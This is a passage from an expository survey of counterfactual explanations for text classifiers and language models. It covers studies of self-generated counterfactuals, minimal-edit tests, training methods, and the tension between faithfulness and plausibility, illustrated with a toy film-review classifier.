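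Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used forward simulation, so the test questions were new texts, not edited ones. The language models saw examples of the classifier's decisions with various kinds of explanation, then predicted its labels for the new texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of these texts.

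A language model that always gave the gold label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when given only the label names, with no explanations or examples. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably, either the same texts led both the models and the classifier to the wrong label, or the gold labels were wrong. Adding explanations changed few of the models' predictions. Telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

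One apparent remedy, replacing the label names with codes such as "Class 1", creates another problem. The language model then has to work out from the explanations what each code means, so an explanation can do well just by revealing this. Poché and colleagues show this with an explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted label. It contained no information about how the classifier makes decisions, but it outperformed every genuine explanation of its type.

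All the language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them. Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models, including more of the classifier's errors in the test questions, and always comparing real explanations with a useless one that reveals the labels.

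These precautions would matter just as much in a test of counterfactual examples. A language model asked for the toy classifier's label for "a gripping sequel" would probably answer "positive" from its knowledge of English, whether or not it had seen edit A. The correct answer is "negative", so such questions can show whether the model used the explanation. Another check is to give the model counterfactuals from a different classifier. If its predictions are just as accurate with those, it learned nothing specific to the original classifier from that classifier's counterfactuals.

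## Language models that write counterfactuals for their own decisions

A language model can classify a text by answering a question about it, and a user can then ask the same model for an edit that would change its answer. Researchers call the edited text a self-generated counterfactual. The method requires neither gradients nor a second model, so it works even with a chatbot available only online. The model could in principle also draw on whatever determined its answer, since the same network produces both the answer and the edit, but researchers disagree about whether models do this.

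### Classify, edit and classify again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed checking a model's counterfactual by having the model classify it in a new chat. In their example, Llama2-70B reads a résumé and answers "no" when a user asks whether the candidate suits a senior software engineering job. The user then asks for an edit of at most five words that would change the model's answer to "yes", and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. In a new chat, it answers "yes" for the edited résumé.

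The procedure has four steps:

1. The model labels the original text.
2. The user asks it for a small edit that would change the label.
3. The model labels the edited text in a new conversation, in response to the same question as in step 1.
4. The researcher compares the two labels.

Checking the counterfactual in a new conversation matters because the old one contains the request for a different label, and the model may just give the answer the user asked for. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, tested this by having models rewrite maths problems so that the model's answer would become a given number. Gemma-2-27B gave that number for 85% of its rewritten problems in the old conversation, but for only 6% in a new one. The old conversation can also lower the success rate. A version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its label for 92% of film reviews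 in a new conversation and 54% in the old one.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. An edit close to the boundary between two labels might change the model's label in one new conversation but not in the next.

### Why a flip does not require self-knowledge

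A model can learn to turn "a dull sequel" into "a gripping film" by learning from other people's reviews what favourable ones sound like, without any information about how it labels reviews itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy similarly argue that a model that imitates people well enough, both when it classifies and when it edits, will pass the check without being able to model itself.

If a language model labelled reviews exactly as the toy classifier does, it might use only its knowledge of English and propose edit B ("a gripping sequel"), which fails the check, or edit C, which passes by luck. Edit A ("a dull film") would be better evidence of self-knowledge, because few readers would expect it to work.

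Results from differently worded prompts give some evidence that models edit for a generic reader. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked Llama2-70B how "you" would classify a text in some prompts and how "a human" would in others, and the results differed little. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the basic prompt refers to "the classifier" as if it were another program, yet Qwen2.5-72B's edits still changed its own label for nearly all film reviews.

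Self-knowledge should be easiest to detect where a model's labels differ from those a person would give. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy kept only texts that the model had labelled correctly, since a misclassified text might already have the label they were going to request. This avoids false successes, but it also removes the cases where knowing English helps least in predicting the model's behaviour.

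### Film reviews, census descriptions and maths problems

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets. The requested answer was a new label chosen at random or, for maths problems, a number 1 to 10 higher than the model's first answer. The table shows how often the four larger models gave the requested answer in a new conversation.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gemma-2-27B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
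|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| Financial tweets | 88% | 82% | 75% | 77% |
| Hypothetical decisions, such as loans | 90% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sentence pairs | 87% | 84% | 23% | 72% |
| Income, from a census description | 67% | 53% | 100% | 34% |
| Maths problems | 13% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The high rates on film reviews came with heavy rewriting, as the average edit distance was between 42% and 72% of the length of the longer text. A model that rewrites half of a one-sentence review can probably change its label without identifying the word that decided it.

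The maths results probably reflect the models' arithmetic more than their ability to explain themselves. In one example, a Llama model correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed one quantity from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. The researchers had also asked for the answer without any working.

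In their results, the larger model within the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families had the higher success rate in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that the smaller models generally succeeded more often. The results agree better than that claim with *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, where larger models flipped their own labels more often.

Both studies also tried asking the model to name the words behind its decision before editing them. The effect varied widely in the tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. Gemma-2-27B's rate on sentence pairs rose from 23% to 72%, while Llama-3.3-70B's rate on hypothetical decisions fell from 90% to 47%. The largest gain, from 0% to 74% for Mistral-Small-24B on maths, may be an error. The model scored 74% without the earlier conversation in view and only 1% with it. Every other model did better on maths with the conversation,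 so the two figures may have been swapped.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* concludes that edits are less faithful when the model names the words first. Its results support this only for some models. Qwen2.5-72B's flip rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%, but the average flip rate over all ten models and both tasks was 62% with the basic prompt and 63% when the model named the words first. The share of changes within passages that human annotators had marked as evidence rose from 40% to 46%. This share measures agreement with people, and edit A would score zero on it if the annotators had marked only "dull".

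### Asking for the smallest edit

In free text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would change a model's decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting structured records into text templates. In one dataset, the model had to use a person's age and education to say whether they earned more than $50,000. The others described houses and patients by four features each.

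Each dataset contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 records. Seven models labelled all of them, each in a separate conversation. The researchers could then look up the label of any edited record and find the closest record with a different label, x*. They measured how much further than necessary an edit went:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

The distance d is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a fraction of that feature's range. If a house is described by four features and the number of bedrooms ranges from one to five, adding one bedroom gives a distance of ¼ ÷ 4, or about 0.06.

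One prompt asked for a revised record that would get the other label. A second asked for the smallest change that would switch the label, explained how to calculate the distance, and told the model to land just across its "internal decision boundary". The table shows averages over the seven models.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, any edit | 97% | 96% | 98% |
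| Excess distance, any edit | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Flip rate, smallest edit | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Excess distance, smallest edit | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Smallest possible edit found | 18% | 12% | 14% |

When the models could make any edit, they nearly always flipped the label but changed the input much more than necessary. To get a house priced over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. This is a correct counterfactual, but the user learns from it only that o3 predicts high prices for the largest houses.

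When the models had to find the smallest edit that would change their decision, they usually made one too small to change it. Excess distances were low in this condition, but they cover only the successful edits, and tiny edits succeed only when the original input is already near the boundary. The low distances therefore do not show that the models had located the boundary. The last row of the table is a better measure because it includes every record.

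In tests of Llama-3.3-70B on house prices, the results changed little when the researchers used 20 rewordings of each prompt or three other distance measures. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, although there was no clear link between general ability and success among these seven.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues expect models to do even worse on more complex data, but free text may be easier in one respect. To find the smallest edit that changes its decision about a house, a model has to identify whether its own threshold is 3,000 or 3,500 square feet, which it can't work out from general knowledge. In a short review, replacing "dull" with "gripping" often moves the text well past any plausible boundary. The basic prompt in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also included an instruction to make minimal changes, and the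 larger models still flipped most labels, though many of their edits may have been larger than necessary.

### Training on the model's better edits

*Macro*, published in May 2026, tested whether training could produce better edits than prompting, which can make edits too large or too small. It used four open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, which sorted sentences and Bible verses by topic in English, German, Chinese, Arabic, Swahili, Vietnamese and Russian.

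The model first writes several counterfactuals for each text. Each one gets a score:

score = w₁F + w₂M + w₃(1 − d(x, x′)/|x|)

F is 1 if the edited text gets the desired label and 0 if it doesn't. If F is 1, M rises with the gap between the model's internal scores for the new and old labels. If F is 0, M rises with the drop in the score for the old label. The last term rewards small edits, where d is the edit distance and |x| is the length of the original text. The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each term counts.

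The highest-scoring edit becomes the preferred one, x⁺, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected one, x⁻. If the model has merely copied the original, the copy is the rejected one. Texts for which no edit changed the label drop out. The training method, direct preference optimisation, then minimises

−log σ( β log[π(x⁺)/π₀(x⁺)] − β log[π(x⁻)/π₀(x⁻)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an edit, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred edit becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

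The table compares this method with a step-by-step prompt and with ordinary training on the preferred edits alone. Results are averaged over the four models and two datasets, and the flip rate counts any change of label.

| | Flip rate | Semantic similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62.5% | 0.65 |
| Training on preferred edits | 67.6% | 0.64 |
| *Macro* | 68.9% | 0.67 |

*Macro* reports relative gains over the prompt of 12.55% in flips (about six percentage points) and 3.13% in minimality, which it measures by semantic similarity. Training on the preferred edits alone achieved most of the gain in flips. The rejected edits mainly helped to keep the changes small.

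The balance between flipping labels and keeping edits small depends on the terms in the score. Removing F lowered Qwen3-8B's flip rate by almost 12 points and made its edits smaller. Without the term for edit size, the model flipped more labels but made far larger edits.

*Macro* attributes the conflict that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found largely to prompts that don't limit the size of edits. Its results show that training can improve both scores at once, but not that the edits come close to the smallest possible ones. Some of the gain came from a 58% drop in the share of outputs that merely copied the original. A copy can't flip a label, however accurately the model represents its own decision rule.

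### Training models to say what would change their behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on facts about their own behaviour. They studied unexpected responses to open-ended prompts, many from real users, instead of text classification. An AI agent looked for such responses, edited the prompts in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

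In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The familiar input names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake, because it occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. In the first, the model answered yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. This skill carried over to kinds of questions not in the training data. For example, users described a personal conflict, added their own opinion about who was at fault and asked the model for a verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict would have changed without the user's opinion. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 9% of cases where it hadn't.

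In the second, the model learned to explain its behaviour in its own words and to describe the edits that would change it. This is closer to writing a counterfactual, because the model has to propose the edit itself. Five other language models then predicted the effects of edits, with and without the explanations. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. These explanations often made confident but wrong claims about specific edits. The untrained models' explanations did not help.

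The training examples were detailed reports listing causes, edits and measured percentages, so the models may have learned to write convincing reports without learning to identify the right causes. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the stronger predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so only very good explanations could have helped them.

### Missing self-knowledge, or the wrong prompt and training

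The failures may mean that language models lack access to their own decision rule. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest this might be because models are not usually trained to predict what they would answer in a separate conversation. Initial training rewards a model for predicting text about the world, and the usual later training rewards good answers.

They also tested two simpler explanations for the failures. The first was that unstable labels could make the smallest edit impossible to find, but 91.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's failed edits on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. The second was poor arithmetic. The models without step-by-step reasoning picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may explain some of their failures. It can't explain o3's failures, because o3 picked the closest house in all 1,000 trials.

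The other reading is that the models could do better with a different prompt or different training. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy stress that a failed check does not prove that a model cannot explain itself, because another prompt might work. DeepSeek-R1-70B's written reasoning gives this reading some support. In 30 examples that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues read, the model never tried to predict its own label for the edited house, and it often wrote as if another model were making the decision.

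But telling the model to predict its own labels made little difference. The researchers gave it a six-step plan that required it to consider at least five edits and predict how it would label each in a new conversation. Its flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its predictions were wrong. This was one model on one dataset, but together with the 20 rewordings of the prompt, the result suggests that the prompt isn't the main cause of the low flip rate.

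Training is a more promising remedy, but a model can improve after training without gaining self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical facts about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with facts about Llama's. If a model could inspect itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model could. Neither did, so both models may have learned about the target from the training facts, without any self-inspection.

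*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of some self-knowledge in models' written explanations. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on structured records and moral dilemmas. Other language models predicted each model's answers to similar questions, with and without its explanation of the first answer. For the top three models in each of five families, the explanations reduced the predictors' mistakes by 30% to 36%. When the explanation came instead from a model in another family that had given the same first answer, the reduction was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller.

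The two findings are compatible. In the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the other models explained their own answers and had no chance to learn how the target model behaves. The small advantage shows that an explanation contains something specific to the model that wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues gave the other model the same evidence about the target and found no advantage. Their study is therefore the stricter test of privileged access, although it covered only two small models.

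A similar test would work for counterfactual texts. A classifier and a second model could both train on the same scored edits for the classifier, then write new edits for it. If both flipped the classifier's labels equally often with edits of the same size, the test would show no sign that the classifier has special access to its own rule.

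## Why the two criteria conflict, and attempts to meet both

Madsen and colleagues consider counterfactual texts excellent as human-grounded explanations but weak on faithfulness, and they attribute the weakness to a conflict between two goals. People want an edit that gives the text the opposite gold label, which does not depend on the classifier, whereas faithfulness requires the classifier's behaviour to guide the search for the edit. Madsen and colleagues name MiCE as a method that meets both goals. Whether any method can do so depends on how closely the classifier's predictions match its readers' judgements.

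### When one edit can change both labels

Suppose there are two possible labels. The classifier f gives the predicted label and a competent reader g gives the gold label. An edit from x to x′ changes both if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(x′) ≠ g(x)

If f and g agree on both texts, an edit that meets one condition also meets the other. If they agree on only one of the texts, exactly one of the two labels changes, so the edit cannot meet both conditions. The edits of "a dull sequel" show the possible outcomes:

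| | Gold label changes | Gold label stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted label changes** | C: "a gripping film" | A: "a dull film" |
| **Predicted label stays** | B: "a gripping sequel" | "the dull sequel" |

Anyone who requires both labels to change keeps only edit C. They reject edit A as adversarial, although it isolates the effect of "sequel". They count edit B as a failure, although it shows that a change big enough to reverse a reader's verdict did not change the classifier's label. Only edits A and B expose the classifier's error, so filtering them out makes a classifier seem to agree with readers more than it does.

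The requirement has stranger results when the classifier mislabels the original. The toy classifier wrongly labels "a gripping sequel" negative. Replacing "sequel" with "film" corrects the error and explains it, but the requirement excludes this edit because the gold label stays positive. The requirement accepts "a dull film", which changes the predicted label from negative to positive and the gold label from positive to negative, so the reader would learn that the classifier would have labelled the review positive if the reviewer had disliked the film.

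MiCE is still subject to the conflict because its search never checks the gold label. Such a check would have discarded the finding that changing the rating in a warm review from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the classifier label the review negative.

Madsen and colleagues also explain why so many methods are no longer connected to the classifier. Researchers often want counterfactuals to make classifiers more robust, and for that purpose they need texts with reliable gold labels and can ignore the classifier. They warn against justifying one method by both robustness and explanation, and call for more work on explanation alone. This advice fits a definition based on the predicted label better than Madsen and colleagues' own definition.

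### Whether better classifiers would end the conflict

*CAuSE* (2025) presents a method that uses written sentences to explain classifiers of combined images and text, and claims that the trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility is inherent. Its evaluation measures faithfulness by how well the explainer's predictions match the classifier's, and plausibility by how closely the explanations resemble human-written ones. An alternative explainer scored higher on plausibility and lower on faithfulness. One would expect this result when a classifier decides differently from people, but it does not show that the trade-off would remain if the classifier decided as people do.

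*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict depends on the classifier. If the classifier works in a way that people find sensible, such as relying on the object in a picture, a faithful explanation will also be plausible. Otherwise, plausibility scores unfairly penalise the faithful explanation. Altmeyer and colleagues likewise want counterfactuals that are "only as plausible as the model permits", so the counterfactuals should become more plausible as the classifier improves.

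Results for language models that explain themselves are consistent with this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, larger models flipped their own labels more often, and more of their edits fell within the passages that people had marked as evidence (a correlation of 0.78 with model size). But the same model wrote and labelled each text, so larger models could be deciding more like people or could just be better at editing.

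High accuracy alone will not end the conflict. A classifier that relies on ratings such as 7/10 can label most real reviews correctly, because ratings and opinions usually agree, but a counterfactual can change the rating without changing the opinion. Searching for a small edit makes this more likely, since changing a rating takes one word and changing the reviewer's opinion may take dozens. The classifier and a reader could therefore disagree more often about the closest counterfactuals than about ordinary texts.

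### Whether the generators are at fault

McAleese and Keane attribute the problem to current methods. They recommend developing new ones that combine the natural text of language models with the reliable label changes of gradient-based search.

Gilo and Markovitch's *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) builds both demands into the definition of a counterfactual:

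x′ ∈ D, f(x′) = y′ and σ(x′, y′) > τ

D is the set of plausible texts of the relevant kind, y′ is the desired label, σ is the classifier's confidence in that label, and τ is the minimum confidence, which the user sets. The method searches for texts that meet these conditions and stay close to the original. Gilo and Markovitch report that human readers in a survey found the resulting texts plausible.

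Here a plausible text is a realistic one, so "a dull film" would pass, since anyone might write it. A text can be both realistic and faithful, so better generators could solve this part of the problem. But if plausibility also means that readers must agree with the new label, the obstacle is the classifier, because it labels "a dull film" favourable and no generator can make that text a favourable review.

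### The demand for one or two causes

The two criteria also conflict even when the classifier and reader agree on every label. People want explanations to select one or two causes, and Madsen and colleagues infer from this that an explanation suited to people cannot reflect a model perfectly.

A counterfactual can be selective and still be accurate. Edit A changes one word, and what it shows about the toy classifier is true, but it leaves out the smaller effect of "dull".

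Being selective means giving up more when a classifier adds up many weak cues. Suppose another classifier also starts from a score of +2, and a review contains ten mildly unfavourable words worth −0.5 each. The total is −3. Removing six words brings the score only to zero, so making it positive takes seven. Any seven will do, so there are 120 equally short explanations, and none of them gives the reader just one or two causes.

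If this classifier also gives "masterpiece" a weight of +4, inserting that single word makes the review positive. The edit is short and easy to follow, and it is the closest counterfactual. But it does not show which ten words made the review negative.

Madsen and colleagues suggest comparing explanations of similar type and selectiveness by how well they reflect the model. For counterfactuals, this means comparing edits of about the same length. Telling readers when a search found no short edit also helps, because the failure suggests that the decision depends on many words at once.

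### GPT-4o in the central bank study

Dobiczek and colleagues encountered the conflict when they tried GPT-4o as a fourth generator for the central bank sentences. They gave it each sentence with several real examples of the current label and several of the desired one, and asked for at most five changes. They did not tell it how the classifier works. As with the other methods, they kept one of five versions of each sentence. The table shows the results for 25 sentences.

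| | GPT-4o | RELITC | PPLM | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that got the desired label | 88% | 80% | 52% | 36% |
| Edit distance | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 74 | 87 | 37 | 86 |
| Computed faithfulness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In one of GPT-4o's edits, a hawkish sentence about risks "weighted toward rising inflation" became a neutral one about balanced risks. Dobiczek and colleagues thought GPT-4o's text seemed the best of the four, though they did not collect ratings for it. They still conclude that its edits add no knowledge about the classifier and are likely to introduce GPT-4o's own biases. GPT-4o also had the highest faithfulness score, which surprised them and which they attribute to the score's heavy dependence on label flips. Its lead over RELITC is far too small to be meaningful with 25 sentences.

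#### Is the verdict fair?

Readers can still learn something about the classifier from these texts. It gave 22 of the 25 the desired label, and each of those results is a fact about its behavior. Altmeyer and colleagues make the same point about any counterfactual that changes the label, though they do not consider this enough for faithfulness.

The classifier also had some influence because it determined which of the five versions the researchers kept. If the attempts had been independent, a success rate of 35% per attempt would have been enough to reach 88%.

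The main weakness of the texts is that they reveal little about this classifier in particular, because almost any competent classifier would change its label when the described risks change from rising inflation to balanced. Edit C has the same weakness, since it would change the toy classifier's label even if someone swapped the weights of "dull" and "sequel".

The rule for choosing among the five versions probably made this worse. To be as faithful as possible to the classifier, Dobiczek and colleagues kept the version it labeled most confidently. Given edits A and C, the same rule would select C, because the toy classifier labels C positive more confidently than A.

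The three sentences that failed to flip the classifier's label might have been more instructive. If economists agreed that one of them was now neutral and the classifier still labelled it hawkish, they would have found an error in the classifier, but the flip rate counts that case only as a failed counterfactual.

### Letting a language model try again

iFlip, the method of Wang, Wang and Feldhus, tries to combine a language model's fluency with guidance from the classifier. The language model retries with feedback, such as a list of important words or its own written critique, until the classifier gives the desired label.

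Compared with three other methods that use language models, iFlip raised the flip rate by 79% on average and lowered similarity to the original by 5%, both in relative terms. The classifier seems to contribute mainly by determining when the process stops. When LLaMA3.3-70B edited news articles to change RoBERTa's label, it succeeded 88.5% of the time with words that SHAP rated as important to RoBERTa, and 90.5% with words important to BERT. Without the stopping rule, OLMo2-7B's flip rate on news topics fell from 80% to 60%, because later rewrites undid earlier successes. This use of the classifier is closer to Polyjuice's selection than to MiCE's search.

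Most of iFlip's edits also work on a classifier that played no part in producing them. With written critiques, LLaMA3.3-70B changed BERT's label for 90% of news articles, and the same texts changed RoBERTa's label for 78%. For film reviews, the figures were 99.6% and 94.2%. Such edits, like edit C, reveal little about what sets one classifier apart from the other. (The two may also share some shortcuts, since they learned from the same datasets.)

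#### The user study

Wang, Wang and Feldhus asked three people to rate edits of ten news articles on a scale from 1 to 6. They compared methods including FIZLE's naive version and CGG, which puts the words most important to the classifier into the prompt.

| Average rating | CGG | FIZLE | iFlip with written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.83 | 3.27 | 5.10 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.67 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
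| Feasibility | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.83 |

The gaps are large and the raters mostly agreed with one another, although ten articles is a small sample. One likely reason for the gaps is that iFlip changes the label more often. FIZLE changed BERT's label for fewer than half of the news articles, so many of the FIZLE texts that people rated probably left the label unchanged and could not show how to reach a different one.

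The instructions also favoured edits that change the gold label. In an invented example, "lower profits this quarter" becomes "lower profits this sports quarter", and the predicted label changes from business to sports. Raters learned to give such an edit a low completeness score because the topic is still business. But this is the same kind of edit as edit A, and it would reveal that one irrelevant word can outweigh an article's topic in the classifier's prediction. The ratings are evidence that readers prefer iFlip's texts, but not that those texts explain the classifier better.

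One article reported that the US Senate had passed a tax bill for manufacturers. CGG replaced many business terms with scientific ones, but the label stayed "business". iFlip turned the bill into a research package with quantum computing, biotechnology, NASA, Google and MIT, and the raters gave this version 5, 5 and 6 for completeness. It is clearly about science, but a reader cannot tell which additions mattered to the classifier.

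Undoing unnecessary changes after a successful edit could improve iFlip's faithfulness. Asking the language model to undo them works less well. With the stopping rule removed, OLMo2-7B was told to shrink its successful edits. When it received SHAP feedback on news topics, its revisions often lost the new label, and the final texts were no closer to the originals.

### Showing several edits and reporting both labels

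A reader who sees "a dull sequel" beside edits A, B and C, each with its predicted label, can work out that the label depends on "sequel" and not on "dull". No single edit shows this. But if an edit has five changes, there are 32 combinations of making or leaving out each change, far more than people want from an explanation.

A more manageable display would pair the closest edit that changes the classifier's label with the closest edit that changes the reader's. For the toy classifier, these are A and B, and together they show how its labels differ from readers' labels. A prediction test would be needed to find out whether people learn more from the pair. They might not, since combining four kinds of explanation in Hase and Bansal's study did not clearly improve people's predictions.

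Researchers could also stop trying to fit both criteria into one score. Reporting a flip rate for the predicted label and another for the gold label is a start, but it hides how often the two change together. If a share p of the edits changes the predicted label and a share q changes the gold label, the share that changes both can lie anywhere between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

In *Truth or Twist?*, BERT's label changed for 31% of 45 edited news articles, while people found a changed label in 80%. Both labels therefore changed for between 11% and 31% of the articles. Only BERT's label changed for between 0% and 20%, and these articles are the most likely to reveal a shortcut. Reporting how many edits changed both labels, only BERT's, only the human label, or neither would give the exact shares. People would have to label the edited texts, but a random sample would be enough.

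### Choosing by purpose

Jacovi and Goldberg say that faithfulness and plausibility are useful for different purposes. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, also argue that an explanation's intended use should decide which matters more, and they criticise research on language models' explanations for overemphasising plausibility.

#### Debugging

A developer looking for faults needs the edits on which the classifier and a reader disagree. Edit A exposes a word that influences the classifier too much, and edit B exposes one that influences it too little. Edit C is the least useful of the three, however much people like it. Plausibility still helps, in the sense of realistic text, because a fault that appears only in garbled sentences may never affect a real user.

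#### Advice to the person affected

Dobiczek and colleagues introduced counterfactuals to their raters as a kind of writing advice. Someone writes a text meant to be positive, a program rates it as unconvincing, and the counterfactual offers wording that better conveys the intended tone. GPT-4o's fluent edits could help that writer, even if they reveal little about the classifier. The researchers' conclusion about GPT-4o therefore applies to explaining the classifier, not to the use they described to their raters.

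The right advice also depends on whether the classifier was correct. Suppose a spam filter blocks a shop's genuine order confirmations. The shop needs to know which phrase to avoid, so the best edit changes the predicted label but preserves the message's meaning and gold label. Madsen and colleagues' definition would exclude this edit. If the message really is spam, the same kind of edit helps the sender get past the filter. Honest advice would then have to change what the message does, which would change both the predicted and gold labels.

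#### Moderation

A moderator has to find the correct label and know when to overrule the classifier. If the classifier accepts a tweet once a hashtag is removed, even though the insults remain, the edit is a useful warning, provided the moderator does not take the new label to mean that the tweet is acceptable. Showing both the predicted label and a human reader's label for each edit would make the difference visible. If there is no time to collect human labels, the display should at least state that the label is the classifier's and may be wrong.

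#### Persuasion

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg list persuasion among the purposes of human explanations, along with learning, checking, teaching and assigning blame. They argue that plausibility is better understood as an aim of the person explaining than as a property of the explanation, and they call pursuing it an ethical issue. A bank that can choose among several true counterfactuals for a refused loan has a reason to show the one that sounds most reasonable. Edit C would suit the bank better than edit A because edit C changes the label without revealing the shortcut.
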